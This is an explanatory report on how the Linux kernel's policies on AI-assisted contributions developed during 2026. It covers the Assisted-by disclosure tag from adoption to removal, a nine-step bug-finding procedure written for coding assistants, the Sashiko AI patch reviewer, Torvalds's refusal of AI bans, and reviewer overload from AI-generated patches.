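> This series makes the driver report its readings in chronological order. Patch 1 adds a sorting function, which Claude wrote from one prompt: "Write a C function that sorts this linked list by timestamp without allocating memory." I rewrote how the function handles empty lists. Patch 2 calls the function and is my own work. Sparse gave no warnings for either patch, and I ran the driver for an hour with two sensors attached.

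Git doesn't keep the cover letter, so she should also put the sentences about Claude and the testing in the first patch's changelog. The tag records the model and the checker. In her description, she adds what she asked for, that Claude wrote one function, and that she changed part of it.

A reviewer would probably ask why Lind hadn't used list_sort(), the kernel's existing function for sorting linked lists, and she would have to answer that herself. If she had no good reason, she could replace Claude's function with a call to list_sort(), and the patch would no longer need the Assisted-by tag.

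Smaller changes to the story give different results under the two documents.

| What happened | Guidelines for contributors | Document for AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| An AI corrected the spelling in a comment | No disclosure expected | Tag, if read literally |
| An AI translated the changelog from Portuguese | Mention it in the changelog | Tag |
| An AI suggested a fix and a person edited it | Say which parts came from the AI | Tag |
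| A person read the AI's fix, discarded it and wrote another | Unclear, unless the AI also found the bug | Probably a tag |
| An AI found a bug and a person fixed it | Name the AI in the changelog | Probably a tag |
| A Coccinelle script changed 40 files, without AI | Include the script | Nothing |

The two documents differ most clearly on spelling corrections. In July 2025, Levin demonstrated Claude changing "dont" to "don't" and crediting itself in a tag. His document sets no minimum amount of help, so an assistant following it would still tag such a patch, although the board had expressly excluded spelling from its guidelines.

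The case of the discarded fix is harder to decide. None of the AI's text is left in the patch, so on a strict reading the board's guidelines don't apply. But the person may have taken the whole idea from the AI, including any mistake in it. A reviewer might well want to know that, and the advice to disclose when in doubt also supports telling them.

Kroah-Hartman was doing something similar to the fifth case when 7.0 came out. According to It's FOSS, he had used AI to help with fuzzing, or feeding a program unusual input to make it fail. He started with the kernel's SMB code, which shares files over a network, found some possible faults and submitted fixes. He also asked reviewers to verify everything themselves before trusting it, which probably helped them more than a tag would have.

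### Two documents that didn't mention each other

Corbet described one document to Torvalds as policy on using generative tools and the other as text for the tools to read. But the second, Levin's, also covers people, since its four duties are all for them. A contributor who used AI needed to read both documents, but in 7.0 neither linked to the other, although they were next to each other in the list of process documents. Stoakes (2026), in *[PATCH] docs*, proposed the missing links in July.

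The README directed coding assistants only to Levin's file, which referred them to four other documents but not to the board's guidelines. These five documents included instructions for writing the tag, but did not mention that the contributor should disclose the prompts. The assistant is in the best position to record the prompts because it has just received them.

Developers later shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", and in October 2026 they dropped the requirement to use it, as Posch (2026) reported in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*.

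### What the April coverage said

Most reports described a compromise in which developers may use AI if they disclose it and take responsibility for the result. TechRadar's *Linux rules on using AI-generated code* called this "a sensible middle ground", and Tom's Hardware praised its pragmatism. Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026) was more sceptical about AI-written code, but described the rules in much the same way.

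That account was broadly right, but it made the policy sound more definite than it was in the documents. Neither document explicitly allows AI-assisted patches. Levin had argued since July 2025 that the kernel already accepted them, and both documents are written on that assumption. Tom's Hardware described the tag as mandatory under "strict new disclosure rules", while It's FOSS noted that Levin had not committed to enforcing anything. It's FOSS also correctly reported that the summit had agreed not to welcome purely machine-generated patches, but neither document made this a rule. The board's guidelines only warn contributors to expect more scrutiny.

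Headlines in Tom's Hardware and TechRadar said yes to Copilot, which neither document mentions. Tom's Hardware added "no to AI slop", a term that isn't in the text either. The January argument was about how strongly to word the guidelines, and Hansen accepted most of Stoakes's addition after Torvalds had spoken. Tom's Hardware wrote instead that Torvalds had ended the argument by dismissing a debate over outright bans.

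TechRadar made the strongest claim about responsibility, reporting that contributors were now personally liable for security flaws and copyright problems. Under Levin's "full responsibility" wording, maintainers know whom to hold to account and can, for instance, refuse that person's next patch. But a text file in the kernel source can't release a phone maker from a copyright claim over the code it distributes.

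All five reports took their rules from Levin's file and left out the board's guidelines, although Tom's Hardware described the January dispute over them. The reports therefore covered the tag but not disclosing prompts, describing tests or the maintainers' right to refuse a series without detailed review. Stoakes had fought for that right partly because of how he expected the press to report the policy. In 2025 he had predicted the headline "Linux kernel welcomes AI patches". Neowin's headline mentioned the rules, but its article ended by saying it was no surprise to see the kernel "welcoming contributions" made with AI.

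A reader of Hackaday's article complained that the tag didn't distinguish between somebody who generated all the code and glanced at it and somebody who built heavily on a small AI-written example. Another reader answered that this was deliberate, because people who send slop like to "creatively interpret" definitions. In its guidelines, the board asks contributors to say which parts a tool affected. That would have helped with the complaint, but the article hadn't mentioned the guidelines.

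## The disclosure tag in use, simplified and then dropped, April to November 2026

The April reports treated the Assisted-by tag as the centre of the policy, but hardly anyone was using it yet. Only 31 commits in Linux 7.0 had the tag. Around the time of the release, 105 of the more than 12,000 commits waiting in linux-next for the following version had it. Use of the tag then rose quickly.

| Commits counted | With an Assisted-by tag | Share |
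|---|---|---|
| Linux 7.0, April 2026 | 31 | Under 1% |
| Waiting in linux-next, April 2026 | 105 | Under 1% |
| First test version of 7.2, July 2026 | 706 | About 5% |
| 7.3 up to its seventh test version, October 2026 | 1,884 | About 10% |

Corbet made the July count. LWN made the October count, which covers 18,533 commits, and Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) repeated it. Drew DeVault, a free-software developer who criticises the use of AI in the kernel, looked at the whole history. His *AI in Linux* (2026) found just over 1,200 tagged commits by 23 July 2026, the earliest from September 2025, five months before Torvalds merged the document that introduced the tag. Work on 7.3 alone then added more tagged commits than DeVault had found over those roughly ten months.

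### Why the counts can't measure AI use

More people were clearly tagging their patches, perhaps because more were using AI or because more had heard of the rule. The tag also doesn't distinguish a patch that an LLM wrote entirely from one where it suggested a test. A few tags may not involve AI at all, since DeVault wrote only that "most" of his 1,200 commits did.

Missing tags were a much bigger problem. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others knew it but left the tag out, partly because they feared a backlash against people who use LLMs. At least one maintainer also deleted the tags before applying patches, according to Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*. In those cases the contributor had followed the rule and reviewers had seen the tag on the mailing list, but it never reached the commit history, where people were counting tags.

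In October Dave Airlie guessed that roughly 90 per cent of contributors were using LLMs. His figure can't be compared directly with LWN's 10 per cent, which is a share of patches, not people. If all contributors sent the same number of patches, and nine in ten of them used an LLM for half of theirs, 45 per cent of patches should have the tag, and more than three quarters of the disclosures would be missing. This is only an illustration based on one maintainer's guess, but many disclosures would be missing even if the true share of contributors were much lower.

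The tag was therefore little help in determining whether AI was making the kernel's releases bigger, the question people most wanted answered in 2026. When the second test version of 7.3 was unusually large in September, Torvalds joked that everybody would blame AI because it was "an easy thing to blame". Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, pointed out that the tag made the question answerable but that nobody had published the number. LWN later counted 1,884 tagged patches in the whole 7.3 cycle. Linux 7.3 had about 4,400 more patches than 6.19, so the tagged patches would explain less than half of that growth even if none of them would have existed without AI. Nobody knows how many of the untagged patches also came from an LLM.

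### Brauner's objection to product names

On 1 July 2026 Christian Brauner asked why contributors had to say which coding assistant they had used. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* complained that the kernel's history had started to work like "a free advertising platform" for AI companies and their proprietary models. Jakub Kicinski had made much the same complaint about Levin's first proposal a year earlier. Brauner couldn't see what the project got in return, and asked whether somebody planned to publish statistics on the most popular models.

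He would have preferred to drop disclosure altogether, because apart from the core contributors most people already ignored it. As a compromise, he proposed replacing the names with the word "LLM", which would still tell reviewers to read the patch carefully. The developers eventually adopted his wording:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Format | `Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]` | `Assisted-by: LLM [TOOL1] [TOOL2]` |
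| Example | `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse` | `Assisted-by: LLM coccinelle sparse` |

Brauner's patch also removed the two lines explaining the agent name and model version. Contributors could still list code checkers after "LLM". The change incidentally ended the disagreement over how to write product names that contain a space.

Ted Ts'o had another reason to make the model's name optional: some developers might be using unreleased products whose names weren't public. But he also thought it was starting to matter which program a developer ran the model in, such as Codex, Claude Code or OpenCode, since the same program can work with different models. The short format left out both the program and the model, which the old one had room for, so anyone who later wanted to find the patches written with a particular assistant would have to go back to the mailing list.

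### Who wanted to know, and what for

The next day, Jeff Layton, a file system developer, posted a patch to remove the requirement. Layton argued that not everyone followed it, that it gave LLM companies free advertising, and that nobody had clearly explained why the project was collecting the information.

Greg Kroah-Hartman replied that if people weren't following the rule, the project should get them to. He told Layton that contributors could make up a name. "I don't care about stats", Kroah-Hartman wrote. He wanted to know whether an LLM had helped to write a patch because that affected how he would review it. If he suspected that somebody was hiding an LLM's help, he could ask, and a contributor who then lied would be responsible for the lie.

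Laurent Pinchart used the information in the same way, and also to decide which patches to review first. But he needed it only when a patch arrived, and only in a form a person could read. In 2025 he had argued that standard tags would help to trace copyright problems. Now he saw little value in the tag and wanted the disclosure in the cover letter or below the "---" line, so that Git wouldn't keep it. He pointed to Kubernetes, a widely used program for running software across many computers. Its developers had just adopted a similar policy, which requires contributors to disclose AI help but forbids them to credit an LLM in an "assisted-by" line or list it as a co-author.

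Layton thought this would give everyone what they wanted. A contributor could explain in a cover letter what the LLM did, and the permanent changelog would stay free of the extra line. Lorenzo Stoakes disagreed, arguing that a reviewer can see a standard tag at once and search for it, but "vague paragraphs not so much".

Stoakes had a practical point, since a maintainer with 200 unread emails can filter them by tag in seconds. But the same search works on any standard line anywhere in the email, such as the one Ryabitsev had suggested for the cover letter in 2025. The developers who wanted the signal for review needed the line to be searchable but didn't need it to be permanent.

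### Honest contributors at a disadvantage

Vlastimil Babka objected to relying on disclosure. He wrote that nobody could enforce it, because a contributor could deny using an LLM even when the patch had obvious signs of one, and there would be no definite proof. He thought this had already happened in memory management. If maintainers then gave disclosed patches a lower priority, the rule would penalise honest people, "so obviously they won't" disclose. Babka wanted to drop the tag and make it easier for maintainers to act on their own judgement when a patch looked like slop.

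Neil Brown had given a similar warning in November 2025. His warning also applied to Kroah-Hartman and Pinchart, because the tag was useful to them only because they treated tagged patches differently.

Pinchart answered that concealing AI use also carries risks, because kernel development depends on trust. A contributor who deceives maintainers can expect them to demand more of every later patch, or to reject it. He hoped that the vast majority of those who knew the rule would follow it even if it put them at some disadvantage. He added that people who promote LLMs claim such large productivity gains that they could surely accept a small penalty during review.

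The penalty Pinchart described affects only people whom a maintainer catches, while a maintainer who puts tagged patches last does so every time. That penalty also matters more to someone who plans to work on the kernel for ten years than to someone sending a single patch. This fits Brauner's observation that core contributors were disclosing and most others weren't. If Brauner was right, the tag mostly marked patches from people maintainers already trusted.

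Mauro Carvalho Chehab doubted that maintainers needed contributors to disclose their use of AI. He found careless AI-written patches easy to recognise from their useless comments, renamed variables and unnecessary rewrites, and from descriptions that read as if a former literature professor had just started as a junior programmer. He thought crediting an LLM was no more useful than crediting a compiler or a search engine. If people wanted a label, he suggested that Sashiko, an AI program that reviews kernel patches, could detect AI-written patches and add a warning to its review. The warning would still be a guess, and Babka's contributor could deny it as easily as before.

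Chehab instead proposed requiring a person to write each patch, or review and modify it, and to understand what it does and why. Maintainers would reject any non-trivial patch that came straight from a machine. Attendees at the 2025 summit had agreed that such patches were unwelcome, but the developers didn't adopt Chehab's wording.

### Recording what the LLM did

Some developers thought that "LLM" gave too little information. Jori Koolstra, who reviews patches from first-time contributors, said the important thing was what somebody had used the LLM for. Another developer proposed adding a comment after the tag, with examples ranging from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does".

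Brauner didn't want to chase contributors for such details. He suggested dropping the kernel-wide rule and letting each part of the kernel set its own, in the documents where many maintainers already describe their special requirements. The memory management maintainers could then ask for as much detail as they liked. The reply was that the project should either find one very simple rule for the whole kernel or drop the tags, and that a note in the cover letter would be enough. Separate rules would have made most sense for disclosure outside the tags. They would have been awkward for anyone whose patch series changed several parts of the kernel, because one patch might need a tag that the maintainer of the next patch deleted.

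Konstantin Ryabitsev showed that the details needn't be much work. He had taught his coding assistant to add them itself in the project's software for handling emailed patches:

```
Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]
```

"Codegen" here means that the LLM generated code. For a bug that an LLM and Coccinelle had helped with, Ryabitsev suggested "LLM [triage, tests], coccinelle". Listing the tasks is more useful to a reviewer than naming a product. If the LLM wrote only the tests, the reviewer can concentrate on whether they check the right things, and if the tag lists "design", the reviewer has a reason to ask the contributor why they chose that approach. But the assistant can report only its own part of the work, so the tag would still include "codegen" if the developer later replaced every line and didn't correct it. Ryabitsev didn't ask for his format to be added to the documentation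 at that point, and it never was.

### Corbet asks for a consensus

On 7 July, Corbet offered to apply Brauner's patch if people really agreed on it, but said he hadn't kept up with the whole discussion over the holiday weekend. Two weeks later, after Brauner and Layton raised it again, he posted it with a shorter changelog. He was still "nervous" about applying it, because he didn't think the documentation maintainer should set this sort of policy.

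He therefore asked the Technical Advisory Board whether it approved. He also asked the maintainer who had been deleting the tags whether the change would be enough to stop the deletions, which he said "would seem to undermine the whole policy". He didn't name the maintainer or explain the deletions, but his question suggests that the product names were at least part of the reason.

Stoakes, Layton and Koolstra had already approved the patch, and Hildenbrand and Chehab now did too. Layton still wanted to abolish the tag and Stoakes wanted to keep it, but both supported shortening it by removing the brand names. By September the Linux kernel source had the new wording.

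### Nine steps for AI tools that find bugs

By September the same file had also gained a section with a procedure that AI assistants "MUST" follow when developers use them to find and fix bugs. The section was not in the version that Corbet was editing on 22 July, which ended with the example of the tag.

AI tools had made it easy to produce a convincing bug report. An LLM might generate a report that a driver uses memory after freeing it, with two pages on the consequences. The maintainer may need an afternoon to discover that another function prevents this. The document says that many unverified reports "happen to be invalid", and that maintainers waste too much time on them and on untested fixes.

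In plain words, the assistant has to:

1. Read all the process documentation, and anything else mentioned in the request, without relying on passages found by searching for keywords.
2. Note exactly which version of the source it is examining, and locate the bug.
3. Try to write a reproducer, a program or set of steps that makes the bug happen, unless the bug is trivial. If the bug turns out not to be real, stop.
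4. Write a fix, preferably in the session in which it found the bug, while its reasoning is still available to it.
5. Build the fix and check that it works. If it doesn't, discard it and try another. The fix must not cause new compiler warnings and must pass the kernel's style checker.
6. Commit the fix with an explanation and a "Fixes:" tag, which identifies the earlier change that caused the bug, but without a sign-off.
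7. Find the right maintainers and mailing lists with the kernel's script for this.
8. State what it could not do, for instance if it couldn't test the fix or write a reproducer.
9. Read the kernel's threat model, which helps to tell a security vulnerability from an ordinary bug, and leave the result for the person to review. The assistant must never send anything itself.

The procedure moves the first checks from the maintainer to the sender's computer. In the driver example, the assistant would try to trigger the fault at step 3, fail, and perhaps find the function that prevents it, so the maintainer would never hear about the supposed fault.

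A bug can be reported without a reproducer, though maintainers may ignore the report. Allowing this is sensible, because some real bugs appear only on rare hardware or when two processors act at almost the same moment. But at step 5 the assistant may test its fix by repeating its analysis instead of running a reproducer, and if it misunderstood the code the first time, it may make the same mistake again. Step 8 then matters most, because the maintainer at least learns there that nobody has seen the bug happen.

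A reproducer also can't show whether a bug is important. The QEMU report that took Alex Bennée so long to read included a test program, but he still couldn't tell whether it mattered that deliberately corrupted data made the receiving end shut down. The threat model in step 9 is meant to help with such cases for the kernel.

Step 4 is based on the claim that an assistant that can find a bug can, with very few exceptions, also fix it. Andrew Morton had been less confident in January, when he said he would replace poor AI-written fixes with his own. Even a bad fix may show a maintainer what the sender thinks is wrong.

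Like the rest of the file, the procedure works only if the assistant reads it and the developer lets it finish. Someone who wants to produce many reports quickly can tell the assistant to skip the reproducers. For people who didn't know what maintainers need, though, the procedure is much more practical than a tag. In the September text, step 6 also required the assistant to add Assisted-by, but that requirement soon disappeared.

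### The Prague summit

About 30 developers attended the Maintainers Summit in Prague on 8 October 2026. Corbet said the project should either enforce the tag or drop it, because few maintainers were asking contributors about AI and the tag provided little information. Brauner called the tag pointless. Torvalds thought many people were ashamed to admit they used LLMs, and worried that a compulsory tag might discourage others from using them at all.

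Shuah Khan still found the Assisted-by tag useful. Thomas Gleixner, a longtime maintainer, half-jokingly proposed a "Not-assisted-by" tag instead, and Arnd Bergmann said it would help him decide which contributors to spend time on. The idea has some logic, because a false "Not-assisted-by" would be a lie. Contributors could leave out Assisted-by just by staying silent, and many could honestly say they hadn't known about it. Maintainers would still have no way to check whether a "Not-assisted-by" tag was true.

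The meeting agreed to drop the tag. According to LWN's report, as LPAR quoted it, "maintainers still want to know about how a patch was created", but the information doesn't need to be in the changelog. The developers suggested putting it in the cover letter, as Ryabitsev had proposed in July 2025, before the tag existed.

LPAR objected that when serious faults appear in future, nobody will readily be able to tell whether they came from LLM-generated code. That is a loss for anyone who wanted a list of suspect commits, as Rostedt and Cook did in 2025. But the list was already poor, because most AI-assisted patches were probably untagged and, since the summer, new tags no longer had to name a model. Existing tags remain in the commit history, and cover letters remain in the public archive, which is harder to search.

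Levin posted a patch on 9 October to remove the tag from the documentation, and more than 50 messages followed. Kroah-Hartman, who had defended the tag in July, now supported its removal. Pinchart argued that the project needed to set clear expectations about AI even if some contributors ignored them. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), Levin's revised patch also removed the checkpatch code that recognised the tag. Anyone who still uses Assisted-by may therefore see the old warning that the tag is non-standard.

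### When the text changed, and what it now requires

Linuxiac noted on 16 October that nobody had merged the patch yet. By 5 November, the kernel's documentation site had a version of the page without the attribution section. The merge window for Linux 7.4 fell between those dates, as the first test version of 7.4 appears in the commit log just after merges labelled 29 and 30 October. Torvalds most likely merged the change during that window, no more than about three weeks after the summit. The short form, "Assisted-by: LLM", had been in the documentation for perhaps three months.

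Many readers will have learned of the decision from a headline such as Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). Slashdot quoted a report from XDA Developers, which said that people "no longer have to declare their LLM usage". Linux Stans' headline was similar, although the article mentioned the cover letter. Posch was more careful, writing that maintainers had fully dropped the requirement to use the tag.

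The coding-assistants file now has no disclosure rule of its own. It contains the licensing rules, the ban on AI sign-offs, the four duties of the human submitter and the nine steps, but it doesn't mention the tag, even in step 6. Near the top, however, it links to the board's guidelines for content generated by coding assistants, a link that didn't exist when 7.0 came out.

Levin's patch left those guidelines unchanged, as Linuxiac reported, so someone who has an LLM write a sorting function is still expected to disclose it. The headlines were right that the tag had been dropped, but they were wrong about disclosure because most reporters overlooked the guidelines, a separate document that had always covered it.

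The documents don't quite match the summit's decision either. The developers in Prague said the information needn't go into the changelog, but the guidelines allow contributors to describe their tools there as well as in the cover letter. A single patch often has no cover letter, so its author would have to use the changelog or the space below the "---" line. In the example from April, Maria Lind would now delete the Assisted-by line from her first patch and keep everything she wrote about Claude in her cover letter.

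## Torvalds's refusal of a ban and the load on reviewers, July to November 2026

In July 2026, while the developers were still deciding how to shorten the disclosure tag, another argument about AI began on the media drivers mailing list, this time over Sashiko, a program that uses LLMs to review kernel patches. Torvalds intervened with his firmest statement so far in favour of AI tools. By November he saw signs that the tools were helping developers catch up with bug reports. That same week, Stoakes gave up part of his review work because of the number of AI-generated patches.

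### How Sashiko reviews a patch

Sashiko monitors the public mailing lists and gives new patches to an LLM with a set of prompts, some general and some specific to one part of the kernel. Chris Mason, whose prompts Ts'o had used for his own AI reviews in 2025, wrote the first versions. According to the Linux Foundation's *About Sashiko*, the program works like a team of specialists. It checks the overall design, looks for security holes, and examines whether the code manages memory and other resources properly and whether processors running at the same time could interfere with each other. It reviews each patch in several stages to improve accuracy and reduce false alarms. Sashiko then comments on the patch, but it can't accept, reject or change anything.

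Roman Gushchin, who works at Google, is one of Sashiko's creators. The program belongs to the Linux Foundation and has an open-source licence. Google pays for the public service and the models it uses, according to Linux.org.ru's *Линус Торвальдс предложил противникам использования ИИ форкнуть Linux или уйти* (2026), a Russian-language news report. The service is close to the free one Brauner suggested at the 2025 summit, where Khan worried that some developers would have no access to AI review. It still depends on a company's generosity, which was Corbet's worry. The project could switch Sashiko to another model, but somebody would have to pay for that too.

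Sashiko's developers say that it finds 53.6 per cent of the bugs in proposed patches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*. They consider this better than human reviewers, because people had already reviewed those patches. That comparison is unfair to people. If the test contains only bugs that human reviewers missed, the reviewers score zero however many other bugs they caught, and Sashiko might have missed many of those. But the figure suggests that the tool is a useful addition to human review, since it would have found more than half of the bugs that people missed.

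The developers put the rate of false alarms "within 20%" and say it is harder to measure. To count a false alarm, somebody has to show that the code is correct, which can take longer than confirming a real bug. If the figure refers to individual comments, a contributor who receives ten may have to investigate two faults that don't exist.

### Who should check the comments

Developers on the media list were discussing whether to connect Sashiko to Patchwork, a program that tracks patches sent to a mailing list. Laurent Pinchart asked that nobody forward Sashiko's comments to a patch's author until a person had checked them. He argued that maintainers who wanted the reviews should confirm which problems were real themselves, so that authors didn't have to sort through the false alarms. He cited the Software Freedom Conservancy's recommendations on AI.

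Gushchin replied that Sashiko was meant to help overloaded maintainers, and that it could hardly do so if they had to check every comment first. He also thought the Conservancy's recommendations were generally negative about LLMs.

He had a point about the workload. If a list received 50 comments a day and each took ten minutes to check, a maintainer would need more than eight hours to check them all. When the comments go straight to the authors, each author has only a few to deal with and already knows the code. But this works best for experienced authors. A first-time contributor may not dare to tell even an automated reviewer that it is wrong, and may "correct" code that had no fault. The maintainer then has to notice the new mistake. Pinchart's proposal would have protected these contributors but given more work to the maintainers, who have the least time.

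The two men might have compromised, for example by checking only the comments sent to newcomers, but Torvalds's reply addressed a much bigger question.

### "Not one of those anti-AI projects"

Torvalds wrote to the media list on the evening of 14 July, Pacific time. Windows Central's *Linux is not a "social warrior project," says its creator Linus Torvalds* printed the message in full. He wrote that he was willing to "absolutely put my foot down as the top-level maintainer" and that Linux was not an anti-AI project. He said anyone who had a problem with that could "do the open-source thing and fork it", meaning take the source code and start a separate version, or "just walk away".

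His main reason was that AI is a useful tool, like the others that kernel developers use. He conceded that its usefulness might not have been clear even a year earlier, but said it was no longer in question and that anybody who doubted it "clearly hasn't actually used it". On AI's mistakes, he said that "natural intelligence" isn't always great either. He still had questions about the economics of AI, and he admitted that it could be painful because it added to maintainers' work and kept finding embarrassing bugs. He thought the solution was to make sure that LLM tools helped maintainers, and he accused some people of covering their ears instead.

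Torvalds ended by writing that the social side of open source matters and motivates many people, but is a side benefit. He said kernel developers work in the open because that produces better technology, and that they decide primarily on technical merit.

Pinchart wanted a person to check an AI tool's comments before they reached contributors. He had not asked for a ban, and he could have made his request even if he thought the tool was excellent. Torvalds's remark about helping maintainers favours Gushchin's side of the dispute, since Pinchart's check would have given maintainers more work, but the remark doesn't address the contributors Pinchart was worried about.

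The message settled that AI-assisted patches were allowed, which neither policy document says explicitly. In January Torvalds had wanted the documentation to stay out of the wider argument about AI. He now took a side in an email, which made his opinion widely known without making it part of the kernel's documentation. The board's guidelines still let maintainers reject a tool-generated patch outright, but Hansen had said in 2025 that Torvalds could step in if a maintainer refused too often. After July, a maintainer who rejected all AI-assisted work had good reason to expect him to step in.

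Torvalds also wrote that nobody had to use AI, but that he would "very loudly ignore" people who argued against others using it. Developers have more control over whether they use AI to write a patch than over whether AI reviews it. A contributor who avoids coding assistants can still receive comments from Sashiko, because each mailing list decides whether to use the service, according to Tom's Hardware.

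### DeVault's reply

Drew DeVault made this point on 23 July, in the article that counted the tagged commits. He wrote that people who opposed AI used to be able to leave it out of their own patches, but that there was "a growing expectation" that contributors would respond to AI-generated feedback. He was willing to believe that many of Sashiko's comments were good, but he objected to the way Torvalds had excluded every other consideration.

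DeVault called the suggestion to fork Linux disingenuous because Torvalds knows that no group outside the project has the people, money and knowledge to maintain the kernel on its own. He noted that the kernel developers deliberately make separate versions hard to maintain, to encourage companies to contribute their code to Linux. For example, they change the kernel's internal interfaces without regard for code kept elsewhere.

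The volume of patches supports his view. Linux 7.3 contained 18,765, so a fork's maintainers would have had to consider about 268 a day over a ten-week cycle just to keep up. To avoid AI-assisted code, they would also have to identify which patches to exclude, and the Assisted-by tag was a poor guide to that even before the kernel developers dropped it in October. In practice, people who object to AI in the kernel can try to persuade the project or leave, and Torvalds had said he would ignore such attempts.

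DeVault also rejected the claim that the kernel is only about technology. He considered its licence, which makes companies share their changes, a political choice as well as a practical one. Torvalds had opposed a new version of that licence partly on moral grounds, so DeVault thought it inconsistent to rule out ethical arguments about AI.

This is a fair criticism of Torvalds's most sweeping sentences, although he had written that the project decides "primarily" on technical merit, which leaves some room for other reasons. It also shows that his remark about doubters who had never used AI doesn't answer his critics in general, because a person can find Sashiko useful and still object to it.

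The harms DeVault listed were higher prices for computer hardware, data centres' use of electricity and water, and job losses. He asked how many tons of carbon dioxide would be acceptable for a better code review. He didn't estimate the emissions from Sashiko's reviews, and the kernel can account for only a tiny part of the world's AI use. His other argument, which doesn't depend on the amount of emissions, was that Linux is influential and Torvalds's support gives AI companies something to cite when they lobby governments.

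DeVault asked Torvalds and the kernel developers to discuss these questions honestly, without proposing a ban or a particular rule. He warned that refusing to discuss them would drive away talented contributors, but gave no examples of people who had left.

### The October email

Pinchart and Torvalds clashed again after the Prague summit, this time over Levin's patch to remove the disclosure tag. Pinchart wanted the project to state what it considered acceptable, according to OpenNET's *Линус Торвальдс раскритиковал предвзятое отношение к AI-инструментам* (2026).

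Torvalds answered on 13 October that he didn't understand "this whole idiotic concept of 'don't use AI for X'", as Linuxiac quoted him. To prove that he understood the machine, Torvalds said, Pinchart should stop using compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, and write his patches in assembler, the lowest-level language that programmers still write by hand. He should also give up his text editor for commit messages, to prove that he could write one without correcting any mistakes. Torvalds then asked, "Do you not see how UTTERLY STUPID those kinds of rules would be?"

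Slashdot repeated a report by XDA Developers that Torvalds had called a ban on AI "utterly stupid". He rejected such rules in the same email, but he used those two words, in capitals, to describe imaginary bans on compilers and editors that he offered as a comparison. Pinchart had objected to removing a disclosure rule. If the project stated what was acceptable, it might also forbid some uses of AI, so Torvalds had some reason to bring up restrictions. But a project can require people to disclose a tool while letting them use it for anything, as the kernel had done since April.

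The comparison with compilers also has a weakness. A programmer who uses a compiler still writes the source code, and reviewers can judge from it whether the programmer understands the problem. Someone who asks an LLM for a complete patch may have written only a sentence, so the patch is much weaker evidence of what they know. Torvalds addressed this by saying he expects people to "understand what they are doing", whatever tools they use. Pinchart would probably agree, and the guidelines already require it. He and Torvalds differed over whether the project should ask for information that helps maintainers check that understanding.

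### Torvalds's own AI-written patches

Torvalds submitted a series of ten patches on the day he wrote that email. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had written the code, the tests and the first version of the documentation, and had reviewed the code under his direction. He ran the speed tests himself. These patches were for the kernel, unlike the small program for displaying sound samples that he had made with an AI assistant in January.

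When many processors read the same file at once, they slow each other down by competing for the same piece of data. Several developers had tried to solve this over the years, with mixed results. Torvalds's version was 23 times as fast in a test written for this situation, though he said "no real load" would show such a gain.

Reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processors act in a particular order, and raised concerns about how the patches affected the way the kernel frees memory. Torvalds handed the work to Kiryl Shutsemau, who had worked on the same problem before.

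One patch series is weak evidence about AI-written code in general. People often make this kind of mistake too, and people wrote the earlier attempts. But Torvalds met both of the policy's main expectations, since hardly anyone understands the kernel better and he had been open about using Claude. The series still had faults for reviewers to find. A contributor who understands the code can answer questions about it better, but other people still have to check it.

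### From a hypothetical problem to the "new normal"

In December 2025, Torvalds called the problems with LLM-written code hypothetical, though he was already enthusiastic about AI review. By July 2026, he acknowledged that AI could be painful for maintainers. In August, he wrote that he wasn't "exactly thrilled" by the size of the seventh test version of Linux 7.2, according to Slashdot's *AI Reviews Bring 'New Normal' to Linux Release Candidates*. He called that size the new normal, with many of the fixes coming from AI reviews.

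Brown (2027), in *Zack's Kernel News*, a column in a magazine issue dated ahead, wrote that Torvalds had consistently treated AI as no different from any other tool. Tom's Hardware wrote that he had changed his mind, having dismissed AI as overhyped in 2024. Both descriptions fit, because he has kept to the principle that the project shouldn't have special rules for AI but has become much more confident that it is useful. He has also stopped treating the extra work as something that might happen in future.

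Other maintainers had noticed the extra work by then. On 18 August, Jakub Kicinski wrote to a kernel mailing list that "We are completely overwhelmed, of course." He saw a "glimmer of hope" because Meta had provided enough money and access to have several leading models review each patch. Using several models filters out some of the faults that a single model makes up, since another model is less likely to invent the same one. In a conversation that quoted his message on the kernel developers' social network, one participant compared the arrangement to a protection racket, in which AI companies cause the overload and then supply the remedy. Meta's help may still be worth having, but it leaves the networking maintainers, like the users of Sashiko, dependent on a large company to keep up.

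### Stoakes cuts back

In the second week of November, Stoakes told the kernel mailing list that he would stop reviewing patches in areas he didn't maintain. He blamed "the current throughput in the kernel resulting from AI-generated series" and apologised, saying he wanted a more manageable inbox. TechPowerUp's *Long-Time Linux Kernel Maintainer Inundated With AI-Generated Submissions Steps Down* quoted the email, in which he kept the areas he maintained but gave up his role as a general reviewer for other parts of memory management and some related Rust code.

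Stoakes, who by then worked at the chip designer Arm, said AI slop was already wasting too much time and "we're only at the start of this", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. He told The Register that AI was part of the reason for his decision. He said he had seen AI-generated patches once a week at first, then daily, and then they made up half of what he saw in review.

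The rule Stoakes had won in January, on refusing patches without detailed review, can make each refusal quicker. But it doesn't reduce the work of reviewing AI-assisted patches from competent people, which deserve a proper review and take as long to read as any others. Stoakes's email blamed AI-generated series in general, without calling them all slop.

If memory management patches still go in unless a reviewer objects, his decision may mean that more of them go in unread, because there will be fewer reviewers.

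### Are fixes overtaking bug reports?

Torvalds was more hopeful when he released the second test version of Linux 7.4 on 8 November. The release was large, partly because he had been too busy to include some code in the first one. He said that "much of this was driven by various AI fixes" and that he would probably stop mentioning it, since everyone could take it for granted. Fikar noted in *Linus Torvalds již vidí světlo na konci tunelu* that most of the fixes were only one or two lines long.

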